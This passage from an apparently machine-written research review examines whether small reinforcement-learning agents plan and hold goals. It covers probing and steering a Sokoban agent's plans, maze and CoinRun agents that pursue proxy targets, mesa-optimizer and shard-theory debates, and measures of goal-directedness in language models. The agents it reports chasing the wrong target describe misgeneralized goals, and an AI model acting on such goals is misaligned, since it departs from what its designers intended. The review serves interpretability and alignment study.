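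The choice of network also matters. The two networks trained with the smallest regions, one-by-one and two-by-two, did not pursue cheese outside the top right, so the team left them out of the regressions. Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained with larger regions were more likely to generalize correctly. You would therefore most expect to find two pulls of similar strength in a network from the middle of this range.

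Brown and Young provide the breadth that this study lacks. They ranked objects for each agent and built a model that simulates how a few hidden quantities, such as how strongly each color or shape attracts the agent, would change during training. The model predicted the preferences of agents with kinds of training history it hadn't been fitted to. But their agents chose between objects, not between an object and a place, and the model doesn't examine the inside of each network, so it can't show that these attractions exist there as separate parts.

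The results are also hard to apply to CoinRun, where the agents showed little or no attraction to the coin. The closest equivalent is the one-by-one maze network, which ignored the cheese once it was moved. If that network also had channels that tracked the cheese, and editing them did not redirect the mouse, it would be a clear case of an agent that detects the intended target but doesn't use it. If the edits did redirect the mouse, it would be harder to explain why the network ignored the cheese.

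## Whether small networks plan, and what planning shows about goals

Mini and colleagues could send the maze agent to a square of their choice by editing one activation, but they didn't establish whether the network predicts where its moves will lead. This matters to realists about goals, because a network that plans would fit their criterion better than a reactive one. If a network forms a plan, predicts its results and then acts on it, researchers should be able to tell from the plan where the agent is heading before it moves.

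### A box-pushing agent

The best evidence that a small network can plan comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can leave a box stuck and make the level impossible to finish.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a Sokoban agent that is model-free, meaning its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a procedure for searching through moves. Unlike the maze network, the agent has memory, because its three main layers carry information from one step to the next. These layers run three times before each move. After 250 million steps of training, the agent solved 97.3 percent of new levels.

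Arthur Guez and colleagues, who introduced this design in 2019, had noticed that such agents solve more levels when forced to wait for a few steps before moving. It looks as though the agents use the time to think ahead, but a complicated set of heuristics might also benefit from extra processing. Bush and colleagues therefore looked inside the network. They count an agent as planning if it meets three conditions:

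- It forms plans, which are sequences of possible future actions.
- It evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences.
- The plans influence what it does.

An agent that met all three would also come close to meeting Ngo and colleagues' standard for having internally represented goals.

### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, like arrows drawn on a map. They trained linear probes to predict whether the agent would later step onto each square and from which direction, and whether it would later push a box off that square and in which direction. They labeled the squares using what the agent did in the rest of the game.

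A probe might compute the answers itself instead of reading them from the network, so the researchers also trained probes on the raw description of the board. When both kinds of probe received information from a three-by-three patch of squares, the probes on the network's second layer scored 0.93 to 0.94 for the four directions of pushing, and those on the raw board scored 0.40 to 0.42. A score of 1 means that the probe finds every push in that direction and raises no false alarms. This result is more informative than finding cheese with a probe, because the agent's future pushes aren't visible in the picture.

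The researchers also tested a rival idea, that the network stores a list of its upcoming moves in order. Probes for these moves did only slightly better than probes on the raw board, so the plan seems to be more like a map than a list.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a similar agent and found that a probe could predict at least 90 percent of its pushes 50 steps ahead.

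### How plans form and change

Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs as arrows, which mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew over the first few steps of a game, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until they met. The network often extended several paths at once.

The network also revised its plans. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a corridor, the shortest way to a target. But the box would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. After more processing, the arrows showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels, the plan first sent two boxes to the same target, then sent one of them somewhere else.

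The researchers also changed some levels during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the network formed a new route around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network switched to it in some levels but not others. The researchers suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching for better ones.

In one test, they removed the player from the level. The network had never encountered such a level and could not affect it, but it still formed paths from boxes to targets. This suggests that its planning depends on the boxes and targets rather than on a learned response to whatever is near the player. In some of these levels, the plan later disappeared, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

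These examples come from levels the researchers built by hand, so they are better evidence that the network can revise plans than of how often it does. A test with corridors of different lengths gives firmer evidence. One box and target were next to each other at the corridor's entrance, and another box and target were at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target earned a reward but sealed the corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra waiting steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, but three when it was 14 squares long. You would expect this if a path has to extend back from the far end before it can affect what the agent does at the entrance.

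### Steering the agent through its plan

To find out whether the agent's plans influence its behavior, Bush and colleagues edited the plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Without edits to its plans, the agent took the short route.

They then edited the network's activations using the directions the probes had learned. On every square of the short way, they added the direction that means "never again". On the first square of the long way, they added the direction for moving along it. They counted an edit as a success if the agent then solved the level the long way. For comparison, they made the same edits with random directions of similar size.

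| Layer edited | Long walk, probe's directions | Long walk, random directions | Long push, probe's directions | Long push, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits clearly worked, but random edits also did surprisingly well. The success of the random edits varied greatly from one set of random directions to another, so disrupting the short route may sometimes be enough to send the agent along the long one. The agent was also much less likely to take the long route without the "never again" edits.

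Another experiment is harder to explain as disruption. In 200 further corridor levels, the agent always pushed the near box onto its target and got stuck. When the researchers edited the network to represent a plan to step into the corridor, the agent solved levels it had always failed. Changing a later part of the plan changed an earlier move, as we would expect if the agent were planning.

Taufeeque and colleagues made similar edits on ordinary difficult levels. They tried to change the direction of a push and succeeded 49.3 percent of the time, or 82.5 percent if success with any of the three alternative directions counted. The edits tended to fail when the new push would have left a box stuck. When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. This looks like an agent returning to its goal after interference with its route, though the researchers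 point out that they had edited only one square, which left conflicting information in the rest of the network.

### Pacing and searching

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that their agent sometimes walked in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. The agent's plans were less accurate than usual when it started to circle, and they improved faster than usual while it did. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75 percent of the early circles. The researchers then trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, and these agents replaced many of their circling steps with standing still. So most of the circling probably gives the network time to finish its plan, though it would look like incompetence to someone who saw only the agent's route.

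It is less clear that the network searches, meaning that it generates several plans and chooses the one with the highest predicted value. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of each plan's value and didn't find one. They also found no relationship between how much waiting a level required and how much work a standard search program did to solve it. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search this way.

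A later study by largely the same team, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explains in more detail how the network selects a route. Certain channels hold the plan, with one group for each direction of movement. The connections between these channels extend a path one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two routes remain for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger route is left. When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

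This study describes the network as a mesa-optimizer, which is reasonable if competition between paths counts as search and path strength counts as an objective. But Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires the network to represent its objective explicitly, and it's debatable whether this one does. There is a much stronger case that the network meets Ngo and colleagues' looser standard.

The study also found a small difference between what the network computes and what training rewarded. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, so shorter solutions score higher, but the values along a path don't reflect its length. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because that route is the first to connect a box with a target. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. The agent still puts boxes on targets, so this is a much smaller departure from what training rewarded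 than running past the coin.

### Networks without memory

The original CoinRun agent and the maze agent have no memory, so they can't improve a plan from one step to the next. In a discussion of the maze experiments, Turner argued that search is very awkward to represent in deep convolutional networks, and considered it "basically ruled out" that such a network would learn a standard route-finding algorithm, even if larger and trained for longer, unless its design changed quite a bit. Turner added that the maze network wasn't too weak for its task. It got the cheese in nearly every training game, and so did a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer.

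Results from Sokoban make the argument less convincing than it was in 2023. Bush and colleagues also trained a network with 24 convolutional blocks and no memory. Probes for its future pushes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and probes for its own movements up to about the sixteenth. The network seems to work out where the boxes should go and then how to walk there, using successive layers where a network with memory could use successive time steps. Editing its plan also changed its behavior, most reliably when the edits were made in the first block. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a nine-block network without memory also represented its future pushes and that, as expected, its plan was no better after several time steps than after one.

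These networks show that representing a plan doesn't require memory. Turner's claim about search is harder to rule out for them. Bush and colleagues call their results for the network without memory preliminary, and in two of the four levels they illustrate, that network hadn't formed a successful plan by the tenth block.

The maze game also requires less planning than Sokoban. Its mazes have only one path between any two squares, so a network could find the route by closing off dead ends one square at a time until only the route remained. Each step needs information only from neighboring squares, which suits convolutional layers, and the method never compares plans. A wrong turn in a maze also wastes only a little time, whereas a wrong push in Sokoban can make the level unsolvable. So even if the maze network computes a whole route, it might not evaluate alternatives.

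CoinRun provides even less reason to plan, even for Shah and colleagues' agents, which did have memory.

Researchers could test the maze network with Bush and colleagues' probes, which would predict whether the mouse will step onto each square and from which direction. They would compare the results with those of probes on the raw image and on an untrained network. If the probes revealed the route to the corner before the mouse set off, and editing that route changed where the mouse went, the network would meet two of the three conditions for planning.

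### Planning toward the wrong target

Evidence that an agent plans would not settle whether it has a single goal or shards. Turner distinguishes between choosing actions by their predicted consequences and searching for whatever best serves one fixed objective. An agent made of shards could do the first without the second. The Sokoban agent fits this description fairly well, since paths for different boxes and targets grow separately and the stronger ones suppress competing ones. But Sokoban is a poor test of shard theory, because every target is worth the same and the agent has to fill them all.

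A skeptic of Turner's view predicted that better algorithms would produce agents that look more like pure reward maximizers. The skeptic gave the example of DreamerV3, which trains a network to model the game alongside the actor and critic networks. The skeptic was willing to bet at even odds that such an agent would get the cheese in more than 90 percent of test mazes after the same training. Turner said that a rate above 90 percent would be somewhat surprising, and above 99 percent very surprising. Even an agent with a good model of the maze could go to the corner if it had learned the wrong reward.

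The Sokoban researchers studied their agents as planners and not as cases of goal misgeneralization. To look for both in one network, you could put a colored rug under every target during training, while rewarding the agent only for pushing boxes onto targets. In the test levels, some squares would have a target but no rug, and others a rug but no target. You would then read the plan before the agent moved:

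- If the paths led only to the rugs, and the agent followed them and planned a new route when you blocked one, it would be planning toward a proxy goal.
- If paths grew from both rugs and targets and then competed, the network would have two separate attractions, as shard theorists expect. You could then check whether the winner depended on distance or on other features of the level.
- If the paths led to the targets but the agent pushed the boxes onto the rugs, the fault would lie in how the network turns its plan into moves.

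You would also need levels with only rugs and levels with only targets, to check that the network can detect each alone. And you would need to train many copies, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that identically trained agents can prefer different features. Repeating the experiment on a network without memory would show whether the result depends on recurrence.

### Looking for goal-directedness in general

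Bush and colleagues could look for plans because they had a good guess about what a Sokoban plan would contain. A general detector of goal-directedness would be more useful if it didn't need such a guess.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to build one by comparing different ways of producing a policy. You can choose a policy completely at random. You can assign random rewards throughout an environment and calculate a nearly optimal policy for them. Or you can put rewards in only a few places, which should produce policies that look further ahead. Their measure is

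G = P(policy | more goal-directed method) / P(policy | less goal-directed method).

A trained classifier estimates the probability p that a policy came from the more goal-directed of two methods. If both methods were equally likely beforehand, the score G is p / (1 − p), so p = 0.8 gives G = 4.

In their simplest experiments, each environment had ten states and four actions, and the classifiers received descriptions of the policy rather than activations. The most useful clue was whether the policy ever stayed in the same state. Policies that stayed in place less, and that passed through states with more onward connections, looked more goal-directed. But like MacDermott and colleagues' measure, this one compares policies with random ones rather than with sensible rules, and Rajcic and Søgaard's critique applies to it too.

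Xu and Rivera trained copies of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, on math problems. Some copies got feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word), and others on only one random token in each text. A classifier learned to use the copies' activations to tell the two groups apart. It then correctly ranked models trained on a different set of math problems, placing those with feedback on ten tokens between the two extremes. So activations contain some information about how a model was trained. But feedback on a random token doesn't give a model a distant outcome to pursue, so this information probably has little to do with goals.

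*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* takes an approach closer to the Sokoban work, comparing GPT-OSS-20B's moves with the map decoded from its activations. In 11 by 11 grids, a small neural network identified what was on each square from the model's activations with 75.7 percent accuracy, compared with 39.1 percent for a linear probe. The decoded positions of the model and its target were usually close to the real ones but often not exact.

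On average, 82.5 percent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 percent were optimal on the decoded one. The researchers take this as evidence that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate map and not from a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but some of the matches must be coincidences, because two of the four possible moves in an open grid often lead toward the target. Overall, more of the moves were optimal on the real grid than on the decoded map, which suggests that the probe misses some of the model's information about the grid.

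The researchers also trained decoders to predict the model's next ten moves. The decoders predicted the next move correctly 41.5 percent of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5 percent afterward. Before the reasoning, they predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3 percent of the time. Random guessing would get all five about 0.1 percent of the time, but that baseline is too low because a model often moves in the same direction twice in a row.

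In another test, the grid contained a key but no door. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were toward the key. The agent that collected surplus keys behaved similarly, but the language model may have learned from text that keys are worth having in games.

The biggest difference from the Sokoban work is in the interventions. When the researchers replaced activations in a single layer, at the positions where they had decoded the map, the model's moves didn't change. The moves did change when they replaced activations in every layer at once, at the tokens describing the grid or just before the move. So although the map and the upcoming moves can be decoded from the model's activations, there is no direct evidence that the model uses the decoded map to choose where to go. Bush and colleagues do have such evidence for the Sokoban agent's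 plan, because changing the plan changed the agent's route.
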